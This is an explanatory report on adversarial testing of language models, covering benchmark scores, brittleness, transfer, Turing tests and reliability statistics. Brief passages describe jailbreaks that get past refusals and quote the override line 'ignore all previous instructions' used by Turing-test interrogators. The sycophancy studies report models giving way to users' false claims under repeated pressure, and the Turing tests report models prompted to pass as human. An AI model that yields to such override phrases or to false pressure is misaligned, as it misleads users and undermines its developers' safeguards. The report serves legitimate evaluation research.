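# Adversarial Questioning of Large Language Models, and Whether Their Gains Carry Over Between Cognitive Domains

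## Hard problems solved, easy questions failed: the two questions and the background they need

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write text, including answers to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers usually measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In adversarial questioning, someone who knows or suspects a weakness in a model writes a question to make it fail. As of late 2026, the two methods give very different impressions of the same models.

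The best models can now solve almost all the problems on the hardest mathematics tests. FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and Tier 4 is the benchmark's most difficult part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the harder ones take days. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table that mostly collects Epoch AI's own test runs, lists another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100%. Only a handful of models score this high. In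 the same table, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 78.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 17.1%.

The easy question shows a picture of a neon sign with five words on it and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The right answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary questions from Google DeepMind, reports that models from several companies get this one wrong. Such mistakes are exceptions for the five best models tested, which answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly at a single attempt, on a set built around questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) notes significant progress on the test over the previous six months. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*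 (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that cleared FrontierMath, as the best scorer, but even it did not answer every question correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues use the phrase "jagged frontier" for this pattern, in which a model can do some very hard tasks but fails some trivial ones.

### How a language model is made and run

Training begins with next-word prediction. The program receives a stretch of text and calculates, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* gave general readers much the same description in 2024. The items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, does the calculation, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure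 shifts those numbers slightly so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gives low probability to the true next token. No term in this formula stands for truth, arithmetic or colour. A model gets better at sums in this stage only in so far as doing sums helps to predict text in which people do them.

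A model trained only to predict the next word continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers to a collection of requests. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring process grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The grades can come from human raters, a second model, or a program that checks a mathematical result. Unlike SFT, RL doesn't need an answer to copy, only a way to tell better answers from worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pre-training (the usual name for the next-word stage) and reinforcement learning among the work that went into the model.

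RL on problems with checkable answers also helped to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model calculates each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so it can use a partial result in later steps. Writing more steps also lets a model use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. Epoch AI, for example, sets a limit of 1,000,000 tokens for each FrontierMath problem. Many models also accept images, which they convert into numerical codes that enter the same calculation as the words.

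The network still outputs only a list of probabilities at each step. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the calculation again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers, and one unlucky choice early on can make the rest of an answer go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 97% chance of naming each of the five neon colours correctly, and that its errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct list is then $0.97^5$, or about 86%, so someone who asks seven times should expect about one wrong answer.

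Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* measures the effect of repeated attempts on harder problems. It covers 32 runs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the same problems from FrontierMath's three lower tiers. The model solved 29% of them in a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Extra attempts helped less and less. A second attempt added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 attempts to 32 added 1.5. Some first-attempt failures were therefore bad luck on problems the model could sometimes solve, but more than half of the problems went unsolved in all 32 attempts.

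### What a benchmark score is

FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, has 43 problems in its current version, two of them public. A model may reason and run Python code, and must then submit a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. Epoch AI normally reports results on the 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% works out to 40 solved.

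Most headline scores are estimates of pass@1, the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. If $p_i$ is the probability of a correct answer to question $i$ and there are $n$ questions, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

Evaluators cannot observe $p_i$ directly, so they estimate the average from one or more runs. The average does not show how failures are distributed across questions. A model with a pass@1 of 90% might always solve nine questions in ten and never solve the tenth, or it might have a 90% chance of solving each question. The difference matters to someone who wants to delegate work to the model, because in the first case they can learn which questions not to give it.

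With only 41 problems, each one is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the scores are coarse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in an earlier round GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on 48 problems, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead Epoch AI called statistically insignificant. Epoch AI's revision of June 2026 also addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve of the original fifty and removed seven. These repairs do not explain the climb from 5% to 97.6%, since the models of mid-2025 also failed nearly all of the 31 problems that needed no repair. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

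A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments as it goes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a software layer, or harness, that suits OpenAI's models, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. Both scores are correct, but quoting either one alone as "what the model can do" leaves out the effect of the harness.

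### Brittleness and transfer

The contrast between the mathematics and the neon sign raises two questions. Does success on complex tasks show an ability that holds up under questioning meant to break it? And does a gain in one domain carry over to others?

The question about breaking concerns brittleness. A model is brittle if its answers change when the question changes only in ways that should not matter, or stay the same when the question changes in a way that should. People who can solve hard problems can usually answer easy questions, because they learned the easier skills first. A mathematician who works on algebraic geometry learned to count long before, and has been reading signs since childhood. Language model training does not guarantee that order. Next-word training mixes primary-school sums with research papers, and RL strengthens whatever earns a good grade. So a high score on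 hard problems is weaker evidence about easy ones for a model than for a person, though how much weaker has to be measured.

The question about reach concerns transfer, a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. The most interesting case is linguistic composition, the handling of new combinations of known words and structures. For example, a person who learns a new verb can immediately understand it with "twice" or "not" attached. Sums, plans and visual scenes also consist of parts in a definite arrangement, so a general skill at combining parts ought to help with all of them. According to a University of Sydney essay (2026), intelligence comes before language in humans, but for large language models "language is the intelligence". If that were true, every other skill would rest on language, so training in language would very likely transfer to almost all of them.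 But training on sentences may just as plausibly adjust a model only to sentences and leave its arithmetic unchanged. To decide between these views, researchers can train a model in one domain and test it in another.

Brittleness and transfer belong together because both involve using an observed score to infer how a model will do on untested cases. For brittleness these are similar cases, such as the same neon sign with other words, while for transfer they are very different ones, such as scheduling deliveries after the model has improved at new sentences. Either inference depends on how the model got its score. 量子位 reported that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, had seen earlier AI attempts try numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. A shortcut that produces the right answer earns the same point as a derivation,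 but it may fail on a similar problem where it doesn't apply, and there is little reason to expect it to help in another field. Transfer is also a claim that improvement in one domain caused improvement in another. A model that is good at both language and planning does not demonstrate this, since one large training run may have improved the two separately.

An older experiment by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol tested something between near and far transfer. They gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" Both groups did well. When the researchers shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, people still did well but every GPT model tested got worse, according to Science News, which quotes Mitchell as calling reliability in new situations "the core of what understanding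 actually means". The models date from early 2024 or before, so the result isn't firm evidence about those of late 2026. But it shows that someone who saw only a model's score on the ordinary alphabet could misjudge how well it would solve the same puzzle in a different alphabet.

The distance between tasks matters even within mathematics. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* says its tests did not assess whether the model could apply techniques from one field to a superficially unrelated one. GPT-6 Astra, which scored nearly perfectly on Tier 4, solved only 2 of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, in a test that required complete, machine-checkable proofs. Human mathematicians have not solved those problems either, so the gap is not a sign of brittleness, but it shows that "research-level mathematics" covers tasks of very unequal difficulty.

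### Wrong answers and refusals

An adversarial question, as the term is used here, is a harmless question that the model tries to answer, and the point of interest is whether the answer is right. Google's launch of Humanity's First Exam, for example, came with a public competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. "Adversarial" is also commonly used in this field for attempts to get round a model's refusals. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and some users look for wording, called a jailbreak, that gets the help anyway. A jailbreak succeeds when the model does something it could already do. Companies test for this separately. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI on changes to its models' refusal boundaries after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

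### What counts as a domain

In this report, a domain is a group of tasks that share a subject matter and a kind of input, such as arithmetic in text, planning, or the reading of images. Evaluators need some such division, and it reflects real differences. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with versions for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version but 164 on the software engineering version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

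The boundaries between cognitive domains are disputable because a single task can require several skills. To answer the neon-sign question, a model has to recognise the words, find the third letter of each, identify its colour, and follow the requested order and format. A failure could come from any of these steps. When Kelly and colleagues built their exam, they began with five broad areas, including visual perception and basic arithmetic. They found in a pilot set of 500 questions that one question often "entangled" several skills, and they ended up with 23 narrower abilities.

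Whether a result counts as transfer can depend on how the domains are defined. Suppose that practice at counting words in a sentence makes a model better at counting coffee mugs in a photograph. This is a striking case of transfer if the domains are language and vision, but merely the result of practice within one domain if that domain is counting. No experiment can settle which description is correct, so a claim of transfer is only as informative as its account of what the model trained on and what the test required.

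## How human testers find failures, and what a single failure shows

People find failures like the neon-sign error by deliberately searching for them. Critics write trick questions by hand, researchers pay crowds to fool a model, judges interrogate models in Turing tests, and some testers insist on a false claim over several turns to see whether the model will agree. Only some of these methods record the questions the model answered correctly, and without that record a reader can conclude much less from the failures.

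### Questions written by individual critics

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote an article for MIT Technology Review about GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that summer. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word, so Marcus and Davis wrote the beginnings of short stories for it to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution involved cutting the door in half with a table saw.

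The article printed only a few examples, but Davis put the full set online. Of its 157 items, he counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of common-sense problems. GPT-3 succeeded on nearly half of the problems that two experienced critics had made up to test it, but someone who read only the article could easily have guessed a much lower figure.

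Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in The Economist some nonsensical questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3, which answered them anyway. It replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and it gave a date for the second time that someone transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt. Hofstadter took this as a sign that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Soon afterwards a post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, reported that GPT-3 largely replied "yo be real" to nonsense questions if the user first told it to. Without that instruction, GPT-3 was continuing a text that contained a serious-sounding question, and in most such texts a serious-sounding answer comes next.

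The blogger Scott Alexander reran some of Marcus's questions on newer versions of GPT-3 in 2022 and got sensible answers to several that earlier versions had failed. Marcus replied that new failures of the same sort were still easy to find. Both can be true, since a model can improve a lot at a kind of question and still get some wrong.

A much larger experiment used questions with a false but plausible assumption. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, had twelve model versions chat about each of 1,000 popular films, and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". By their estimate, only 11.6% of the films refer to Hitler. OpenAI's GPT-5 confirmed the scene for 46.1% of the films, and a second message that insisted on the scene raised the total to 67.9%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the figures were 7.8% and 9.2%. These models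 are a year or more old, and the numbers may not hold for their successors. But the experiment gives a rate for each model, which a few striking answers in a magazine cannot. It also suggests that plausible questions can be more dangerous than absurd ones, because people often misremember films but are unlikely to ask in earnest about the diet of fried eggs.

### Paying people to fool a model

For Adversarial NLI, a dataset published in 2020, Yixin Nie and colleagues paid people to find a model's failures. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each annotator saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement for which that answer was correct. If the model then gave a different answer, the annotator earned a bonus, and other people checked that the annotator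 was right. If the model answered correctly, the annotator could try again.

After the first round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the questions they had just collected, and had annotators test it. About 18% of attempts in the first of the three rounds produced a confirmed error. The rate fell to about 8% in the second round and stayed near that in the third, which drew on more varied passages. The typical annotator needed two tries to get an error from the first model and four from the later ones. The main advantage of this record over a critic's article is that it shows how hard the failures were to find. GPT-3 was not used to collect the questions, yet it did little better than guessing on them, so the failures were not merely quirks of the models the annotators had tested.

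In 2020, Facebook's AI researchers opened Dynabench, a website meant to make this permanent. Anyone could try to fool a current model on natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis or hate speech detection, and a new round would begin whenever the models had improved. Both projects, now over, tested models that each had one narrow task. Once chatbots could respond to almost any question, anyone with an account could look for failures without a special platform.

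Researchers continued to use models to select questions after both projects. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it. Its contributors were mostly specialists writing about their own fields, whereas in Adversarial NLI an ordinary person could find an error in a few minutes.

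### Interrogation in a Turing test

In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a program and has to say which is the person. The program fails when its replies reveal that it is a program, and there is no answer key to grade them against. The test is still a form of adversarial questioning, because the interrogator can follow up on anything that looks weak.

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the most careful recent version of the Turing test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a human witness and a program, side by side on a split screen. The program was one of three language models or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models got only a short instruction to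 convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

In a separate run, 205 people from Prolific had fifteen minutes for each game. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human, so guessing would produce 50%. The five-minute figures come from Jones and Bergen, and the fifteen-minute figures come from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

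| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not reported |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not reported |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The equal figures for LLaMa, a model from Meta, are a little misleading because the five-minute figure combines two groups. Students chose LLaMa over the human 45% of the time, while the Prolific group did so 65% of the time. Everyone in the longer test came from Prolific, so the fairer comparison is between 65% and 56%. More time may have helped, though not enough for people to detect the model reliably.

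Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen point out that few people did this, and that those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily produce another.

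Interrogators did well when they judged how directly a witness dealt with questions, or when they noticed that a witness didn't know something, which was a sign that the witness was human. A model that answered everything perfectly would therefore do badly in this test, and passing it doesn't show that a model makes few mistakes. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

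People can identify a model much more often under stricter test conditions. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the Turing test. In the simple version, each participant chatted with only the model for two minutes. In the stricter version, each participant questioned the model and a person side by side for five minutes. They first took a short quiz on the instructions, and they were offered a bonus for a correct verdict. When the model had a human persona, 18 of 41 people identified it in the simple version and 22 of 31 in the stricter one. Without a persona, the counts were 28 of 41 and 27 of 29. The samples are small, and the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped. They also cite a study in which interrogators with unlimited time identified GPT-4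 Turbo in 97% of cases.

There is little evidence that experts do better. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, and Dolan lists expert judges as a topic for future research. More material doesn't always help either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who tried to tell real multi-user discussions from generated ones were right 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect.

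Human interrogators may miss differences between people and models that are still detectable. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. The human interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in text, was right in 89.4%. Some of this advantage may come from the age of the material, since newer models could have been trained on text by the older ones. The personas that fooled people also affected Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% when the witness had a persona, while GPTZero's hardly changed. GPTZero did poorly on ELIZA, but Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it every time.

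Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found the same gap with more than 3,800 human judges and no conversation. The judges read two short explanations of a story character's behaviour, one by a person and one by a model, and tried to tell which was which. They were less accurate with GPT-5's text than with GPT-4's. But a simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors, punctuation and length still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was a far better judge than the people were. So when a panel of testers finds nothing wrong, the result reflects the panel's ability to detect faults as well as the model's performance.

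### Pressure over several turns

Some testers supply a wrong answer themselves and see whether the model accepts it, whereas those described so far wanted the model to go wrong on its own. *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this over several turns, when most research on false information used single questions.

After their questions about Hitler, Dutta and colleagues built a more general test called HAUNT, which needs no answer key. A model first writes two true and two false statements about a film. It then sees the four statements without their labels and sorts them into true and false. Finally, a user describes the two false events to the model as favourite scenes from the film. If the model accepts these scenes as real, it contradicts what it wrote in the first step and, in most cases, its answers in the second.

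DeepSeek's model accepted 64.6% of its own false statements and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, xAI's Grok 4 accepted 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. Accuracy in the sorting step did not predict these differences, since Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek all sorted about 91% of the film statements correctly. These three models would have scored about the same on a benchmark where each question is asked once in a neutral tone, although Gemini and DeepSeek accepted their own false statements more than five times as often as Grok.

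Each model faced its own false statements, and some sets could have been easier than others, which weakens the comparison. This probably doesn't explain Claude's good result. The other four models sorted only 85% to 87% of Claude's statements correctly, compared with 92% to 97% of GPT-5's, so Claude's false statements seem to have been relatively subtle, unless Claude labelled more of them wrongly. Dutta and colleagues also acknowledge that without an independent answer key they can't always tell whether a model gave in or corrected an earlier mistake.

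The percentages also depend heavily on how the user applies the pressure, even when every conversation is about films. GPT-5 accepted about 13% of its own false scenes but confirmed a Hitler reference in about 68% of films after two messages.

In HAUNT, the user never disputes a correct answer that the model has just given. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, comes closer to testing such disputes, using exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Under sustained misleading persuasion, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 27.32% of them correctly, compared with around 70% in ordinary testing. Tan and colleagues also used persuasion to correct wrong answers. This control is important because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on resistance but be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake.

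The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) reports that, of seven older models, GPT-3.5 most readily reaffirmed false statements repeated in a conversation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least readily. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another. Four of the seven corrected their errors every time when given a second chance. The researchers also rated one of those four, DeepSeek-R1, the most persuadable, though part of that rating came from sarcastic replies that they could not interpret reliably. Still, a readiness to revise answers may help when the user is right and do harm when the user is wrong.

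### What a found failure shows

Suppose that a model answers 99% of easy questions correctly, and that a tester keeps asking such questions until one goes wrong. If $p$ is the chance of an error on each question and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ questions is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a model fails each question with probability $p = 0.01$ and a tester asks $n = 300$ questions in an afternoon, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If the tester publishes a failure, readers can't tell from it alone whether it came on the first question or the three-hundredth.

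A single failure is enough to refute a company's claim that its model never makes a certain kind of mistake, but it shows very little about how common the mistake is. A model that errs on 1% of easy questions would very probably fail at least once in 300 tries, and one that errs on 10% almost certainly would. Learning that a tester found an error within 300 questions therefore hardly helps a reader decide between the two rates. If the tester had asked only one question, an error would be ten times as likely under the higher rate, and so would be evidence for it.

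To judge what a failure shows, a reader needs to know how many questions the tester asked, and for failures that circulate on social media nobody knows this. If users ask a model ten million easy questions in a day and it errs on one in 100,000, about a hundred people will have a wrong answer to share. The number of questions also matters when a tester finds no errors. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen easy questions correctly, its error rate on such questions is unlikely to be 1% or more, because a rate that high would produce a clean run at most about 5% of the time.

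Good testers don't choose questions at random. Marcus and Davis chose physical and social situations that they expected GPT-3 to misunderstand, and Adversarial NLI's annotators learned from each attempt. The $p$ in the formula is then the error rate on questions that the tester would think of, which may be far higher than the rate on questions that ordinary users ask. A high rate is still useful to know, especially if the model has to deal with people who want it to fail, but it isn't an estimate of everyday reliability. KhudaBukhsh, who led the HAUNT research, gives another reason to search for failures. In WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026), he describes a language model that might do double integrals well and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". Nobody would guess that weakness from the model's skill at integrals, so testers have to look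 for such gaps and then measure how common they are.

Selecting questions that one model failed also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each score 90% on the same 1,000 questions. Each model gets the same 100 questions wrong every time, and the two sets of errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that model A got wrong, model A scores 0% on the new test and model B scores about 90%, although they are equally good.

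Phang, Chen and colleagues tested for this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions, and found that the ranking of the models could change with the choice of filter. In smaller experiments, they found that Adversarial NLI particularly disadvantaged the models that annotators had tried to fool when writing it. The filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "hard" questions were probably just unclear. Humanity's Last Exam is open to the same distortion, because it took only questions that several leading models had failed. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the elementary test with the neon sign, may be too, depending on whose errors were used to select its questions.

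### Telling a repair from a memorised answer

Once a failure becomes famous, people write about it, usually including the right answer. The next model may be trained on those pages, and its developer may also add the question to the fine-tuning examples. If the new model answers correctly, it may have improved at that kind of problem, or it may have learned only that answer. The best-known case is counting the r's in "strawberry", and the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash spread in much the same way in 2026.

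New variants of a question can separate the two explanations if nobody published them before the model's training ended. A model that has learned to count letters should do about as well on other words as on "strawberry". When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. This looks like a repair that worked for "strawberry" but not for "blueberry". However, it is a single failure that somebody published because it was funny, so the arithmetic above applies to it. A proper test would compare the model's error rates before and after the repair on a few hundred words that nobody had made famous.

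Adversarial NLI came close to such a test by accident. Its second model was trained on questions from the first round and then tested on new ones, and the rate of confirmed errors fell from about 18% to about 8%. A model that had only memorised the old questions would not have gained much on new ones, so some of the improvement was general. But the second model was also of a stronger type and was trained on other additional data, so the fall in errors can't be attributed to the collected failures alone.

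The clearest evidence on memorised answers comes from school mathematics. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write over a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public benchmark that was probably in many models' training data. They matched the new problems to the old ones in difficulty and compared the scores. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more readily reproduce the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops solved most of the new problems they would have been expected to solve, so memorisation explained only part of their scores on the old ones.

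GSM8K has thousands of problems, though, so memorising any one of them does little for a model's score. A single famous question is much easier to patch. To detect such a patch, a tester would have to write variants when the failure first appears, keep them private, and put them to each new model alongside the original. If answers to the original improve but answers to the variants do not, the developer has fixed that question without fixing the underlying weakness.

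## Asking again and rewording: how reliability on easy questions is measured

Private variants can reveal that a model has been patched for one famous question. To measure how reliably it answers easy questions in general, testers need to ask many questions, and repeat and reword each one. They are looking for one half of brittleness, answers that change when they should stay the same. A brittle model might count the coffee mugs in a photograph correctly, then give a different number when someone asks again or rewords the question.

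Psychologists make the same two checks on tests for people. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of work that applies such methods to language models, reports that the order of the answer options and small changes in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) can systematically shift the output. Results on reliability are mixed and depend on the model, the test format and what the test measures.

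### Right once and right every time

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Pass@k is the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ answers are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k .$$

With one attempt, the probability of at least one success and the probability of succeeding every time both equal $p$. With more attempts, the first rises and the second falls.

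| Chance per attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99.99% | 92.2% | 72.4% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | under 0.01% |

The best measure depends on whether the user can tell which answers are right. If a program can check a mathematical proof, a user can generate many attempts and keep one that works, so a high pass@k is valuable. If a model reads thousands of receipts and nobody looks at the results, pass^k is closer to what the user needs.

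Evaluators calculate pass^k for each question and average the results across the benchmark. Unlike pass@1, this average depends on how failures are distributed across questions. If a model always fails the same tenth of the questions and always passes the rest, its pass@1 and pass^4 are both 90%. If it instead has a 90% chance of passing each question on every attempt, its pass@1 is still 90%, but its pass^4 is 65.6%.

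Evaluators have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of answers. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers right, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no error:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

With five correct answers out of six, for example, the estimate of pass^4 is $5/15$, or one third, so one wrong answer removes two thirds of the credit for that question. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* criticises simple success rates and pass@k-style scores as convenient but fragile on small or costly benchmarks.

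### How Humanity's First Exam works

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure reliability under both repetition and rewording. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that did this for elementary tasks in both text and images. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations. According to Faisal, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

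The search for questions began with social media posts that showed elementary errors by newly released models. Kelly and colleagues then wrote new seed prompts, so that no model could have seen the answers. Each seed had to test a single ability, and reviewers had to agree that it met three criteria:

- Simplicity: someone can easily explain the task and what went wrong.
- Relatability: people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without expert knowledge.
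- Shock value: a failure looks absurd in a model that can do much harder things.

A seed also had to produce at least one error from a calibration panel of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model answered four times. Of the 321 seeds that met these requirements, 136 ended up in the exam. The finished families are spread unevenly over 20 categories. Thirteen families test whether a model can follow strict instructions about format or what to leave out, and only three test basic arithmetic.

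Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The models had no web search and couldn't run code, and each one answered every prompt six times. The main score is family pass^4, for which all 16 answers in a family have to be correct, four for each of its four prompts. If $p_{fj}$ is the chance of a correct answer to prompt $j$ in family $f$, the score corresponds to

$$\text{family pass}^4 = \frac{1}{136}\sum_{f=1}^{136}\ \prod_{j=1}^{4} p_{fj}^{\,4} .$$

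The best score, 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, equals 125.7 families, so it can't be a simple count of families passed. Averaging over the possible choices of four answers from the six would explain the fraction.

The leading models score similarly on single answers. Faisal gives a pass@1 of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Scores differ much more on family pass^4, where the top five models average 85.8%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scores 18.6%.

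Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, the lenient counterpart to the strict score, on which the top five models all score 100%. They call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. So even the weakest models can produce right answers in nearly every family, but not consistently.

### Scattered or clustered errors

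If every answer had the same chance of being correct and errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 of 97.8% would mean it got all 16 answers right in $0.978^{16}$ of the families, or about 70%. It did so in 92.4%. Across the top five models, pass@1 scores between 96% and 98% would give 52% to 72% of families with no errors, but the actual figures were 80.5% to 92.4%. Their errors must therefore cluster in a minority of the questions.

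The clusters also seem to extend beyond single prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% over 136 families, with 16 answers each, comes to about 48 wrong answers. If these were scattered at random, about 41 families would contain at least one, but they fell in the equivalent of only about ten. That averages more than four errors per affected family, and one prompt that failed all four times would account for only four. The model must therefore have made errors on at least two of the four prompts in some families. This points to a weakness at a kind of task, such as tracing a path through a picture, more than to an unlucky choice of words.

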